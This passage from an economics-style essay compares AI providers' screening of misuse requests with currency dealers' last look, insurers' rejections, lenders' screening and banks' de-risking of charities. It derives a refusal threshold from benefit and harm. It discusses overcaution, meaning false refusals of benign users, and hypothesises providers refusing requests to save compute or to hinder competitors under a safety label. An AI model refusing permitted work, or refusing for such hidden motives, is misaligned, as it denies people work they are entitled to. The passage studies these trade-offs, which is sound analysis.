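Suppose a screen flags 1 per cent of benign requests and 3 per cent of the requests in such a project. Refusing the flagged requests would still let 97 per cent of the project's requests through. But over 1,000 requests, an ordinary account would have about 10 flags and the project about 30. If flags are independent, selecting accounts with 20 or more would catch about 98 per cent of such projects and about 0.3 per cent of ordinary accounts.

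That is still a poor reason to ban anyone automatically. If a million accounts of this size included ten such projects, the rule would probably pick out all ten, along with about 3,000 ordinary accounts. A provider would have to look more closely at what each of these accounts was doing. It would also have to wait for the flags to accumulate, and some of the harm might happen before then.

Flags are unlikely to be independent of one another in practice. A toxicologist whose everyday work resembles misuse could collect more than 20 flags within weeks. Judging accounts by their flags may therefore spare most people an occasional refusal but put a few specialists under constant suspicion. Identity checks could clear some of these specialists.

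Growth in ordinary use can make misuse harder to find. In the earlier example of a million benign requests and a thousand misuse requests, the screen produced 10,000 false flags and 900 correct ones. With two million benign requests, human reviewers would have to sort through 20,000 false flags to find the same 900 correct ones. The effect is weaker than in Kyle's market, though, because the classifier is still as accurate on each request, and having more users on the service doesn't make an answer more valuable to a misuser.

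A provider that examines each account separately could miss a project spread across several, because accounts, like Zhai's wallets, do not correspond neatly to people. To connect the accounts, the provider would have to retain even more data. If a project uses more than one company's models, each provider may have too little of the record to recognise it.

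## Currency dealers who may refuse a trade after seeing it

Many currency dealers can compare a customer's request with the latest market price and then turn it down, a right traders call last look. The dealers in Kyle's model and in Glosten and Milgrom's have to fill every order at the price they set. A currency dealer with last look is therefore a closer match for an AI provider, which also decides whether to refuse after seeing the request.

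### Stale quotes and the last-look window

Currencies have no central exchange. The most common currencies may trade on more than 20 electronic networks, and a large dealer can have thousands of price streams open to customers at once (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2018, *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look*). When the market moves, the dealer has to update all of them, and for a moment some still show an old price, known as a stale quote.

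Suppose a dealer is offering euros at $1.1002 when news pushes the market up and other banks start to bid $1.1006. A trader with a fast connection can buy a million euros from the dealer, immediately sell them elsewhere and make $400 without risk. This is called latency arbitrage because it exploits latency, the delay before new prices arrive. A company treasurer who happened to click on the same stale quote to pay a supplier would cost the dealer just as much.

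Dealers also complain of "spamming", in which a trader splits a large order into small pieces and sends them to many venues at once. Each dealer quotes a good price for what looks like a small order. They then all try to buy back the same currency while its price rises.

The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a forum of central banks and private firms, describes the steps of last look in its *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021). The dealer streams a price and the customer asks to trade at it. The dealer then knows which currency the customer wants and how much, though on an anonymous network it doesn't know who is asking. The dealer first checks that the request's details are in order and that the customer has enough credit. Then it compares the quoted price with its own current price, and rejects the request if the gap is larger than a set tolerance.

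If the dealer in the example now offers euros at $1.1008, the gap is six hundredths of a cent. A dealer with a tolerance of two hundredths would refuse both the fast trader and the treasurer. The dealer usually has milliseconds to decide. After the refusal, the treasurer still needs the euros and will probably have to pay more for them.

### One rule for fast and slow traders

Cartea and colleagues model a dealer with two kinds of customer. Fast traders always see the newest price and trade only when a stale quote gives them a guaranteed profit. Slow traders trade for other reasons and sometimes hit a stale quote without knowing it, which may help or hurt them. The dealer cannot tell the two apart, so it applies one rejection threshold to everyone. Competition pushes the spread down to the level where the dealer makes zero profit, as it does in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

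In the paper's main example, 15 per cent of traders are fast, slow traders see the newest price four times out of five, and price moves tend to continue in the same direction. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for this example at several thresholds, scaled so that a typical price move between two updates is worth $100 on a trade.

| Dealer rejects if the price has moved against it by | Spread | Share of slow traders' requests rejected | Share of fast traders' requests rejected | Slow traders' full cost |
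|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejects | $12.10 | 0% | 0% | $12.10 |
| $350 | $10.00 | 0.5% | 5% | $11.70 |
| $249 | $6.50 | 2% | 16% | $11.30 |
| $150 | $0.90 | 9% | 38% | $12.50 |

The full cost includes the spread, the gains that slow traders lose when the dealer rejects their luckiest trades, and a charge for the trouble of each rejection. Cartea and colleagues set that charge at half the threshold.

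They calculate that a threshold of $249 is best for slow traders. It cuts the spread almost in half but lowers slow traders' full cost by only about 6 per cent. When a slow trader buys at a stale price just before the market jumps, he makes the same gain as an arbitrageur, so the dealer cancels the trade. If the market falls instead, the trade stands, so slow traders bear all their losses from chance price moves but lose some of the gains.

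The same threshold rejects 16 per cent of fast traders' requests (the catch rate of last look as a screen) and 2 per cent of slow traders' requests (its false refusal rate). Slow traders still account for about 42 per cent of the rejections because they are much more numerous. A fast trader's expected profit falls by 27 per cent, from about $68 to about $50. This is a larger fall than the share of requests rejected because the rejected trades are the ones on which fast traders would have made most.

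At $150, the spread nearly disappears, but slow traders now account for most of the rejections and are worse off than they would be without last look. The best threshold also depends on the customer, since someone who has to trade immediately may prefer to pay a wider spread for a guaranteed trade.

The screen works better when prices have momentum, as they tend to when somebody is spamming the market. The price then keeps moving against the dealer after a fast trader's request, which makes the request easier to recognise. When prices tend to reverse, part of the loss may have disappeared by the time the dealer decides, so the dealer accepts more of the fast traders' requests.

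Even a catch rate of 16 per cent removes a large part of the dealer's losses, because the price check measures the loss itself and so catches the costliest requests most easily. An AI provider cannot assume that its classifiers will catch the most harmful requests most easily, since a person planning serious harm has good reason to disguise the request.

### Two venues with different rules

Customers who dislike last look can trade elsewhere, so Cartea and colleagues also model a second venue where dealers must honour every quote. Slow traders choose the venue where their full cost is lower, and fast traders the one where their profit is higher. Anyone who switches pays a fixed cost. Dealers at both venues adjust their spreads as the mix of customers changes.

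In their numerical examples, 200 fast and 800 slow traders start out split between the two venues, with 500 at each. Fast traders make up 25 per cent of customers at the last-look venue and 15 per cent at the firm venue. Switching venues costs $5 on the scale used above. Fast traders earn more where dealers cannot reject their trades, so some move to the firm venue, and its spread widens. They stop moving when the remaining gain no longer covers the cost of switching. Both venues survive, with fast traders making up around 20 per cent of customers at each.

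The last-look venue can end up with the wider spread. If its dealers reject trades only when the price has moved at least $400 against them, its final spread is $16, compared with $15 at the firm venue. It still has slightly more than its share of fast traders, and its dealers reject too few of those traders' orders to compensate. With a threshold of $350, more of the fast traders leave, and the last-look venue's spread is $13, compared with $17 at the firm venue.

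The outcome is different if the last-look venue starts with few fast traders. Slow traders find that venue cheaper and move there, which leaves the firm venue with a larger share of fast traders. Its dealers have to widen the spread, and more slow traders leave. Eventually the fast traders follow them, probably because a wide spread leaves little to gain from a stale quote, and the firm venue closes.

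Low switching costs also make it harder for two venues to coexist. When Cartea and colleagues halve the switching cost to $2.50, one venue takes all the trade, and from most starting points it is the one with last look. These examples use invented parameters and assume that dealers know the exact mix of customers, so they show what could happen in a currency market rather than what usually happens.

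Fast traders who move from the last-look venue to the firm venue raise costs there, and the wider spread gives ordinary customers a reason to return to the last-look venue. This effect is weaker for an AI provider that screens strictly. If misusers move to a lax provider, most of the harm may fall on outsiders, so the service there needn't get worse for ordinary users, and they would have no reason to return to the stricter provider.

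### When refused customers stay away

In Cartea and colleagues' model, customers compare venues, but a rejection doesn't change their view of a particular dealer. In practice, a customer who keeps being refused may send fewer requests. *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (Barzykin, 2026) adds this effect to a model of a dealer who chooses both the prices to quote and the requests to reject. Barzykin works at the bank HSBC, but the paper doesn't represent the bank's views.

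The dealer in this model has a rejection score between 0 and 1, which is a running average of past decisions. Each rejection raises the score a little and each acceptance lowers it. The higher the score, the fewer requests arrive. When a request does arrive, the dealer accepts it if

*z*(δ + *Y* − *p*) ≥ *J*.

Here *z* is the size of the trade and δ is the dealer's markup over the middle of the market. *Y* is the price move since the customer's quote, negative if it went against the dealer, and *p* is the cost of adding the trade to the dealer's existing position. The left side is the profit from accepting. *J* is the change in future profit caused by a rejection, and it is normally negative. Economists would call its size the shadow cost of a rejection.

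Suppose a customer asks to buy a million euros. The dealer's markup on the trade is €40, but the price has moved against the dealer by €60 on the full amount. The trade would lose the dealer €20, ignoring its effect on the dealer's position. The dealer would still accept it if they expected a rejection to cost €25 in future business, but would reject it if they expected that cost to be only €10.

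Barzykin's numerical results suggest that even a mild reaction from customers to rejections greatly changes the dealer's best policy. With a delay of one second between quote and request, and customers who don't react, the best policy is to reject 33 per cent of requests. If customers react so weakly that a dealer who rejected everything would lose only about 18 per cent of its requests, the best policy is to reject 6 per cent, and the spread widens from 0.53 to 0.80 basis points. A dealer with no right to reject would quote 0.89. The customers' reaction also removes nearly three-quarters of the right's value to the dealer.

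Sometimes a dealer gains nothing from rejecting trades, even if customers never react. In another of Barzykin's examples, which leaves out the rejection score, this is the case as long as requests arrive within 100 milliseconds of the quote. The currency in the example moves by about 1 per cent a day, which means a typical move of roughly 0.11 basis points over 100 milliseconds. The dealer earns about 0.4 basis points from the spread on each trade, so the price rarely moves far enough to turn the trade into a loss. As in Adadurov and colleagues' comparison of the two defences, a faster system can replace screening.

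When a dealer's rejection score is already high, one more rejection does less damage, so the dealer becomes more selective. The dealer also quotes tighter spreads, because these attract more requests, and accepting some of them lowers the score sooner. A customer who looked only at the quoted spread would miss that the dealer had become more likely to reject the trade.

Barzykin assumes how strongly customers react to rejections rather than estimating it, but suggests that a dealer could estimate it by comparing the number of requests in each hour with the rejection rate in the hour before. An AI provider could run a similar test on its users, and if refusals drive them away, it has a commercial reason to answer borderline requests. However, a provider that considered only its own profit would probably refuse too few requests, because, unlike the currency dealer, it may not bear most of the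 losses from those it should have refused.

### One large customer's record

There is little public evidence on what last look costs customers. Some comes from *The Role of Last Look in Foreign Exchange Markets* (2015), in which Norges Bank Investment Management, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, examined its own currency trades. It tracked how often each dealer rejected its orders, how prices moved afterwards, and what the same dealer quoted next.

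Rejection rates differed substantially between dealers but generally didn't appear to depend on trade size or price volatility. This is surprising if dealers use last look to protect themselves from stale quotes, because quotes go stale faster in a volatile market. Norges Bank Investment Management concluded that risk management did not play a significant role in dealers' decisions to reject trades. It also saw some evidence that prices tended to move against it after a rejection, but warned that this might reflect the period and currencies it had studied.

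Despite this, the fund judged last look favourably overall. It found that customers got the benefits, such as tighter spreads and larger amounts on offer, without disproportionate costs from rejected trades on average, and it credited competition between dealers for this. The fund publishes no figures for these findings. It is also an unusual customer because it can negotiate terms, monitor each dealer and choose which ones to approach for every order, so a small company may well do worse.

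The main concern was how a dealer could use what it learns from a request. When a customer asks to buy a large amount of a currency, the dealer learns that the customer wants to buy, and still knows this if it rejects the request. Before deciding, the dealer could try to buy the currency itself. If it could buy for less than the customer would pay, it could accept the request and keep the difference. If not, it could reject the request. A dealer who did this every time would profit without taking any risk.

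### Keeping only the profitable trades

A dealer can abuse last look simply by waiting, without trading in the window. Suppose a customer with no special information buys at $1 above the middle of the market, and over the next few moments the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $3. A dealer who always honours the quote makes $4 if the price falls and loses $2 if it rises, for an average profit of $1. A dealer who waits and rejects the losing trades makes $4 half the time and nothing otherwise, which doubles the average profit to $2 at the expense of an ordinary customer.

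The right to refuse a trade is more lucrative when the dealer can wait longer before deciding, because prices have more time to move. Under the usual assumption that prices move randomly, waiting four times as long doubles the typical move.

The British bank Barclays paid a $150 million penalty to the New York Department of Financial Services in November 2015 over its use of last look. The law firm Steptoe explains in *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look* that the regulator accepted dealers' use of last look to defend themselves against faster traders. But it objected that Barclays had used last look as a "general filter", rejecting orders when price movements during the hold period suggested they would be unprofitable for the bank. The regulator also criticised Barclays for telling customers too little about how the system worked.

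Some of the concealment was deliberate. The Independent quotes a 2011 email in which the bank's head of automated currency trading told staff not to discuss last look with the sales team. If rejections suddenly rose, staff were to "just blame it on the weekend IT release". A customer who sees only that a trade has failed can't easily tell whether a technical fault or the bank's policy caused it.

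As part of the settlement, Barclays adopted a symmetric rule, which rejects a trade when the price has moved too far in either direction, including when the move would have favoured the dealer. In the example above, with a tolerance below $3, the dealer would have to reject every trade and would gain nothing from waiting. Barclays made the change in September and October 2014, after the investigation began. But it forgot to update one trading platform, and according to London South East's *Barclays Pays USD150 Million Over Foreign Exchange Trading Probe*, 7 per cent of its trading volume stayed under the old rule until August 2015.

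A symmetric rule cancels some trades that neither side objected to. Barzykin studies an alternative in which the dealer rejects a trade after a large price move against the dealer, but gives the customer a better price after a large move in the dealer's favour. With a one-second delay and customers who don't react to rejections, the dealer does best under this rule by rejecting 17 per cent of requests, about half as many as under unrestricted last look. In return, customers pay a spread of 0.71 basis points instead of 0.53.

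### The current rules

The GFXC's *FX Global Code* contains the industry's main standards. Principle 17 describes last look as a risk control for checking that a request is valid and that its price is still current. Dealers should tell customers what they use last look for, how long the decision usually takes, and how price changes in either direction affect that decision. They shouldn't invite requests merely to gather information, with no intention of accepting. They also shouldn't trade on a request while deciding whether to accept it, unless they have agreed to fill it without taking any market risk and to pass on to the customer everything they trade.

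Principle 17 does not require symmetric rules. The 2021 report on last look says that both symmetric and asymmetric rules exist in the market, and asks dealers to disclose which they use. It does, however, consider any delay beyond the time needed for the checks to be contrary to the principle. It asks dealers to be able to give at least a broad reason for each rejection, and advises customers to watch for dealers who take longer to reject than to accept, or whose rejections tend to come before a sharp move in the price.

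The Code creates no legal obligations, but regulators can give it some force. In November 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority formally recognised the updated Code and said that it does not permit additional hold times. FX Markets' *FCA move brings regulatory risk to use of hold times* warned that individuals at firms that kept them could face investigation. Morgan Stanley and UBS removed their hold times and Goldman Sachs confirmed it had none, while NatWest Markets was keeping its own, according to Risk.net's *Morgan Stanley and UBS remove FX hold times, new disclosures reveal*. Barzykin describes an immediate decision as current institutional practice.

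Disclosure has made less progress. According to the GFXC's *Minutes* (2026), the committee's index listed 1,549 statements of commitment to the Code by June 2026. Yet few dealers and trading platforms had adopted its standard disclosure sheets, which would let customers compare dealers' policies. The committee's working group blamed low awareness and the fact that the sheets are voluntary.

An AI provider could abuse refusals too. If its users pay a flat monthly fee, it saves money on computing whenever it declines a request. It could also decline work that would help a competitor and call the refusal a safety measure. Its users would find this harder to detect than a currency trader does, because the trader can at least check which way the price moved after a rejection.

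## Banks and insurers that turn applicants away

Banks and insurers often turn a person away altogether, whereas a currency dealer who rejects one trade will usually consider the same customer's next one. They refuse the person because of something he or she shares with many harmless customers. Being riskier than average doesn't explain why an insurer refuses such people, since it could usually charge them more instead.

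### Why insurers refuse whole groups

*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) studies Americans who cannot buy individual insurance at any price. The country's four largest health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual policies between 2007 and 2009. Long-term care insurance, which covers nursing homes and professional care at home, is probably harder to get. *Long-term care insurance within married couples* cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of Americans aged 50 to 70 could not qualify for a private policy.

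Hendren's explanation is that these applicants know things about their own risk that an insurer cannot find out. An insurer can see from medical records that a woman has had a stroke, but she also knows whether her children would look after her and how hard she would work at physical therapy to stay out of a nursing home.

People who buy insurance give up money if they have no loss and receive money if they do. For someone with a 20 per cent chance of a loss, a fair price is 25 cents, paid only if there is no loss, for each dollar received if there is one. But everyone with a higher risk would want the same deal. If the people with a risk of 20 per cent or more average 60 per cent, the insurer has to charge $1.50 to break even, six times the fair price for the first person.

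Hendren calls this multiple the pooled price ratio. With *p* for a person's own risk and *A* for the average risk of everyone whose risk is at least *p*, it is

*T*(*p*) = [*A*/(1 − *A*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Hendren proves that no insurance can be sold without a loss to the insurer if, for every *p* below 1,

*u*′(*w* − *l*)/*u*′(*w*) ≤ *T*(*p*).

Here *w* is a person's wealth, *l* is the size of the loss, and *u*′ is the value of one more dollar. The left side is the value of a dollar after the loss divided by its value without the loss. If it equals 1.5, people would pay up to 50 per cent more than the fair price for a little insurance. When risks are spread evenly between zero and 100 per cent, *T* never falls below 2, so the market stays closed unless people would pay more than double the fair price. Offering a choice of deductibles or partial cover doesn't help, because the condition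 rules out every menu of contracts.

Hendren measured what people know using the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans for years. It asks them to estimate the percentage chance that they will move to a nursing home within five years, that their health will limit their work within ten, and that they will live to a particular age. Hendren compared the answers with what later happened, and used insurers' internal guidelines to identify the people they would reject. Many people answered zero, 50 or 100, so the final estimates allow for rounding as well as bias and random error.

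Among people whom insurers would reject, the answers helped predict all three outcomes, even after Hendren accounted for the information that insurers use to set prices. Hendren found no clear evidence that they did so among people whom insurers would accept. Long-term care insurers also refuse everyone over 80, however healthy, and healthy people's answers began to predict nursing home stays at about that age.

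The table shows Hendren's estimate of the lowest markup over the fair price at which a market could exist, along with rough figures for what people would pay.

| Insurance | Markup needed for people insurers reject | Markup needed for people they accept | Markup people might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% | No more than 60% for most 65-year-olds |
| Disability | 66% | 7% | 46% to 109% |
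| Life | 42% | 35% | About 37%, from a simple calculation |

The evidence is strongest for long-term care insurance. For disability insurance, the markup needed is within the range that people might pay, although Hendren thinks that range is probably too high. For life insurance, the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, and the markup needed for rejected people could be between 8 and 78 per cent.

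These results can explain why insurers refuse some groups while the rest of the market works. Only 22.5 per cent of the people long-term care insurers would reject entered a nursing home within five years. If they had all faced that same risk, an insurer could have charged for it. But their risks differed in ways that only they knew about, whereas healthy people seemed to know little that the insurer didn't. An insurer that refuses the rejected group can sell to healthy people without attracting mainly the worst risks.

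An AI provider that charges everyone the same price needs less reason than an insurer to refuse a whole group. Because it cannot charge more for a dangerous subject, high average harm may be enough reason to refuse everyone who asks about it, as in the earlier virology example.

Some people whom insurers would reject as individuals can get cover through an employer. More than 30 per cent of American non-government workers have group disability insurance, compared with 3 per cent who have an individual policy. Hendren suggests that groups may be better at dealing with private information, but doesn't test this. People usually take a job for reasons other than its insurance, so an employer's staff should include plenty of good risks. An AI provider that sells access to a whole hospital or university may benefit in the same way.

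### Screening by price or by data

Lenders can often learn more about each applicant than insurers can. In *Screening with Price and Data*, Li and Shimer (2025) ask when a lender should set loan terms that keep bad borrowers away, and when it should let them apply and use data to identify them. In their model, good borrowers always repay and bad borrowers never do. Applying costs each borrower something, and not every applicant meets the lender.

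The terms can separate the two groups because a bad borrower keeps the whole loan, while a good borrower keeps only what is left after repaying. If repaying costs a good borrower $24, raising the loan from $28 to $32 doubles the good borrower's gain from $4 to $8, but raises a bad borrower's gain by only a seventh. If the lender also halves each applicant's chance of getting the loan, good borrowers can still expect to gain $4, while bad borrowers can expect only $16 instead of $28. Bad borrowers then won't apply if applying costs them more than $16.

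This works only if applying is expensive enough for bad borrowers. The table gives the points at which the outcome changes, calculated from Li and Shimer's equations with the figures they chose to represent Upstart, an American online lender. The borrower repays the loan at $1 a month for four years, and applying costs a good borrower 50 cents.

| Cost of applying for a bad borrower | Outcome |
|---|---|
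| Above about $1.77 | Separation by price: bad borrowers stay away, and the lender accepts every applicant it meets |
| Between about $0.09 and $1.77 | Pooling with selective acceptance: both groups apply, and the lender uses data to reject some applicants |
| Below about $0.09 | No trade |

Li and Shimer put the actual cost for a bad borrower at 56 cents, so the lender offers good and bad borrowers the same terms. To keep bad borrowers away by price alone, the lender would have to lend $223 in return for payments it values at $34.

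Pooling has two further requirements, one of which is informative data. If the data were uninformative, the lender could always do better with a contract that attracted only good borrowers, and lending would stop once a bad borrower's cost of applying fell below about $1.60. Informative data therefore keeps the market open when that cost is between 9 cents and about $1.60.

The other requirement is that the lender cannot promise in advance how strictly it will check applicants. If it could, it would promise to keep checking even when all its applicants were good, and bad borrowers would stay away. Without that promise, a lender with only good applicants would have no reason to check them, and bad borrowers would come back. An AI provider might be similarly tempted to relax its screening after a long period without serious misuse.

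Sending a request to an AI model costs a misuser very little, so in the adverse selection model the provider has to rely on data or close. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, which raises the cost, but probably not enough to deter someone who badly wants an answer.

The quality of the data then matters a great deal. Li and Shimer assume a simple relationship between a lender's two kinds of error. If *t* is the share of bad borrowers that the lender rejects and *f* the share of good borrowers that it rejects,

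1 − *f* = (1 − *t*)¹⁻ᵃ.

Data quality, *a*, ranges from zero (useless) to one (perfect). For Upstart it is about 0.49, and the most profitable policy in the model rejects 92 per cent of bad borrowers and 73 per cent of good ones. An AI service that refused 73 per cent of benign requests would lose most of its users. With data of this quality, a provider with a false refusal rate of 1 per cent could catch only about 2 per cent of misuse. Catching 90 per cent at the same false refusal rate, as the screen in the earlier example did, would require an *a* of about 0.996.

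A lender with better data can end up making more bad loans if it chooses to serve a riskier group. In Li and Shimer's simulations, a traditional bank approves about 10 per cent of applications, and 3.9 per cent of its loans default. Upstart has better data and approves about 25 per cent, but 4.1 per cent of its loans default. An online retailer with still better data approves 44 per cent, and 3.7 per cent of its loans default. An AI provider with a better classifier might similarly start answering requests on subjects it used to refuse, and so answer more misuse requests than before.

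### When refused customers harm other people

A borrower who defaults mainly harms the lender, but a money launderer may be profitable for a bank while harming other people. *Regulation of Selection Technologies* (Obidzinski and Verdier, 2026) models a monopoly that faces customers like the money launderer. The monopoly sells a high-quality service and screens applicants. Those it refuses use a lower-quality service from competing firms that don't screen, much as a refused AI user might turn to an open-weight model.

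Customers in this model choose whether to comply with the law. Breaking it earns them extra money, and people with more money value the better service more, so non-compliant customers may be the most willing to pay. The firm makes a type I error when it refuses a compliant customer and a type II error when it serves a non-compliant one. The probability of a type I error is the false refusal rate, *f*, and the probability of a type II error is 1 − *t*, where *t* is the catch rate.

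Suppose everyone has a legal income of $100. The lower-quality service is free. The better one costs $40 but makes a person's income worth twice as much to them, so an honest customer who gets it gains $60. If *f* is 10 per cent, honest applicants can expect to gain $54, so people comply if they could make less than that by breaking the law.

Someone who could make $110 from crime would gain $170 from the better service, nearly three times as much as an honest customer. If the firm catches 80 per cent of criminals and each one caught pays a $40 fine, a criminal will apply only if crime would bring in more than $100. People who could make between $54 and $100 from crime break the law and settle for the lower-quality service.

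If *f* rises to 20 per cent, an honest applicant's expected gain falls to $48, and people who could make between $48 and $54 from crime stop complying. False refusals can therefore cause some of the behaviour that screening is meant to prevent. This effect is probably weak for serious AI misuse, since a chemistry student is unlikely to poison someone because of a refusal. But honest users who are refused may learn to hide their purpose or reword their requests, which would make them harder to tell from misusers.

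The firm has three possible strategies. It can charge a high price and serve only criminals, without screening anyone. It can set its price and screening so that no criminal finds it worthwhile to apply, which Obidzinski and Verdier call de-risking. Or it can serve both groups and refuse some people from each, which they call imperfect blocking.

The firm considers only its own profit, so its choice generally differs from what would be best for society. When it refuses an honest customer in the example, it counts the $40 price it loses but not the $60 the customer loses, so it may screen too strictly. It may also screen too loosely, because it ignores the harm that criminals do to others unless someone makes it pay for that harm. As a monopoly, it also charges too much, which drives away honest customers and leaves fewer people with a reason to comply.

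### How fines can hurt honest customers

Supervisors often fine firms for serving criminals but rarely for refusing honest customers. According to Obidzinski and Verdier, raising the fine for serving criminals can make screening worse. This happens when price and screening are substitutes, meaning that a firm gains less from raising its price when it screens better. The firm then responds to a higher fine by charging more and putting less effort into screening.

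Suppose the fine leads the firm in the example to raise its price from $40 to $50. With *f* still at 10 per cent, an honest applicant's expected gain falls from $54 to $45. A weaker screen may also refuse fewer honest people, but even if it refused none of them, their gain would be only $50. If the price rose only to $42 and *f* fell to 5 per cent, their expected gain would rise from $54 to about $55.

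Price and screening can also be complements, and then a higher fine sometimes increases both. If the stricter screen also refuses more honest people, both changes hurt them. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a high fine raises the price so much that only criminals still buy the service. An even higher fine would make serving criminals unprofitable, and the firm would exclude them.

If society's best option is to keep out every criminal, a large enough fine for serving them will make the firm do so. But a screen that deters every criminal may be expensive or turn away too many honest people, so a screen that lets some criminals through may be better. In that case, the fine has to be high enough to make the firm screen applicants, but low enough that it doesn't exclude every criminal. Sometimes no fine meets both conditions, and the regulator needs at least one more policy tool.

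A penalty for refusing honest customers isn't always the best policy. In another of the paper's numerical examples, the penalty doesn't help because it takes too much of the firm's profit. Reducing the fine that criminals pay makes imperfect blocking possible, but honest customers then pay a higher price. A price cap does more good overall and leaves honest customers better off.

The case for imperfect blocking depends partly on how the model measures welfare. Obidzinski and Verdier count a criminal's gains as a benefit to society and subtract the harm to others separately. Few people would count a poisoner's satisfaction with a useful answer as a benefit. An AI regulator who left out such gains would have less reason to tolerate misuse, but would still have to consider how many benign users a stricter screen would refuse.

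### Lawful charities without bank accounts

De-risking is banks' term for closing or refusing the accounts of a category of customers they consider too risky. It is tempting because the expected fine for keeping a customer can exceed the income from the account. Suppose a bank earns £200 a year from a charity's account, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the charity finances terrorism, which would lead to a £5 million fine for the bank. The expected fine is £500, so the bank closes the account.

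If the account is worth £2,000 a year to an honest charity after fees, closing it does much more harm than good, even if the fine reflects the full harm of a mistake. The bank would keep the account open if wrongly closing it cost the bank more than about £300. A law that made AI providers liable for harm done by their users, but set no penalty for refusing benign users, would similarly encourage providers to turn benign users away.

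British charities have had many problems with banks. Mercadante, writing for the charity membership body NCVO, reports that 6 per cent of organisations had accounts permanently closed and 11 per cent had lost access to their money through frozen accounts or cancelled cards, often without explanation. *Banks step up for charities CAF Bank chief urges*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, cites a survey by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, in which 18 per cent had difficulty opening an account. The head of CAF Bank, which specialises in charities, attributes the growing number of closures partly to a belief that charities are more likely to be involved in financial crime.

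Banks often treat the whole charity sector as high-risk. ICAEW's *Banking for charities* notes that this label catches many small local charities that don't accept donations from overseas. Like Hendren's insurers, the banks judge applicants by a trait that is easy to see instead of the one that matters. A bank could learn more by checking a local charity's accounts and trustees, but that may cost more than the bank earns from the customer.

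Muslim charities appear to have particular difficulty. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* describes a study in which 68 per cent of the Muslim-led charities that responded had trouble opening accounts. But only 19 responded, according to Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025), so the figure represents about 13 charities. Charities with problems may also have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to. The study's examples still show that the consequences can be serious. One aid worker in the Middle East recalled that after banks held up payments, local suppliers came to the charity's offices and demanded their money at gunpoint.

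Evidence on small firms is more limited. FF News' *Banking Circle* reports that large banks have withdrawn services from smaller banks and payment companies, and links the withdrawals to money laundering fines. But Banking Circle, which commissioned the research, sells banking services to such companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

None of these surveys can show how many accounts banks closed because of the difference in penalties. Many of the problems are administrative. The Charity Finance Group's *Banking administration takes up 12 million hours of charity time each year*, based on its 2026 survey, found that the most common difficulty was changing who can sign for an account. This affected 53 per cent of charities, down from 75 per cent in 2024, after the group worked with banks and regulators to simplify the process.

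Regulators occasionally penalise a bank for turning away lawful customers. Obidzinski and Verdier describe how the French authority fined Société Générale €800,000 over its treatment of people with a legal right to a basic account, including irregular account closures and incomplete basic services. Because French law gave these customers that right, the authority could fine the bank without judging whether each of them was a good risk.

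British charities have no right to a basic bank account. In January 2025, the government promised a law requiring banks to give customers more notice and a specific explanation when closing their accounts, but it did not guarantee charities a basic account. An explanation would help an honest charity correct a mistake, but it could also help a money launderer avoid the same mistake next time. An AI provider that explains its refusals in detail runs a similar risk.

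## A break-even condition for an AI provider that accepts or declines

A bank deciding whether to keep a charity's account compares the income from it with the expected fine. An AI provider can similarly compare, for its whole service, the benefit of answering benign requests with the harm from misuse that gets past its screen. This comparison gives a limit on how much misuse the service can receive before it does more harm than good. The condition below is original but built from standard decision theory, and the figures in its worked example are invented.

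### Benefit and harm per request

Let *b* be the benefit of answering one benign request and *h* the harm from answering one misuse request, in the same units. For each benign request that arrives, the provider also receives *m* misuse requests. It answers a share 1 − *f* of the benign requests and fails to catch a share 1 − *t* of the misuse. If screening costs *c* for each benign request, the service is worth

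(1 − *f*)*b* − *m*(1 − *t*)*h* − *c*

per benign request. Here *h* includes harm to outsiders.

If screening costs nothing, the service breaks even as long as

*m* ≤ (*b*/*h*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*).

Without a screen, *f* and *t* are both zero and the limit is *b*/*h*. A screen therefore multiplies the tolerable misuse ratio by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*). If one misuse request does enough harm to cancel the good done by a thousand benign ones (*h* = 1,000*b*), an unscreened service can tolerate one misuse request per thousand benign ones. A screen with a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false refusal rate of 1 per cent raises the limit to 9.9 per thousand.

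A stricter screen can raise this limit and still be the worse choice. One that catches 95 per cent of misuse requests and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of benign ones would raise the limit to 19 per thousand. But if only one misuse request arrives for every 10,000 benign ones, that screen leaves a net benefit of 0.945*b* per benign request, compared with 0.98*b* for the looser one, because it refuses many more benign requests to prevent very little extra harm.

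Screening is worthwhile if *mth*, the harm it prevents, exceeds *fb* + *c*. At one misuse request per 10,000, the looser screen is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 per cent of *b*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second language model could double a provider's costs. They instead use a probe, a small classifier that runs on calculations the main model has already made. In one arrangement, only the 8 per cent of requests that the probe classifies with the least confidence go to a language model. Since screening can be this cheap, the rest of the example sets *c* to zero.

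### The rule for a single request

A provider with some evidence about a request should choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states this principle for classifiers in general. Refusing a benign request causes a loss of *b*, and answering a misuse request causes a loss of *h*.

The evidence can be summarised by an evidence ratio, *L*. If a request's wording and context are 20 times as common among misuse requests as among benign ones, *L* is 20. Multiplying *L* by the misuse ratio gives the odds that the request is misuse. The provider should refuse if those odds multiplied by the harm exceed the benefit, or *Lmh* > *b*. The refusal rule is therefore to refuse when

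*L* > *b*/(*hm*).

If *h* is 1,000*b* and *m* is 0.0001, the threshold is 10. A request with a ratio of 20 has odds of misuse of 1 in 500, so answering it has an expected harm of 2*b* and a benefit of about *b*. The provider should refuse it, even though it is 99.8 per cent likely to be benign. The provider should answer a request with a ratio of 5, because the expected harm is only 0.5*b*.

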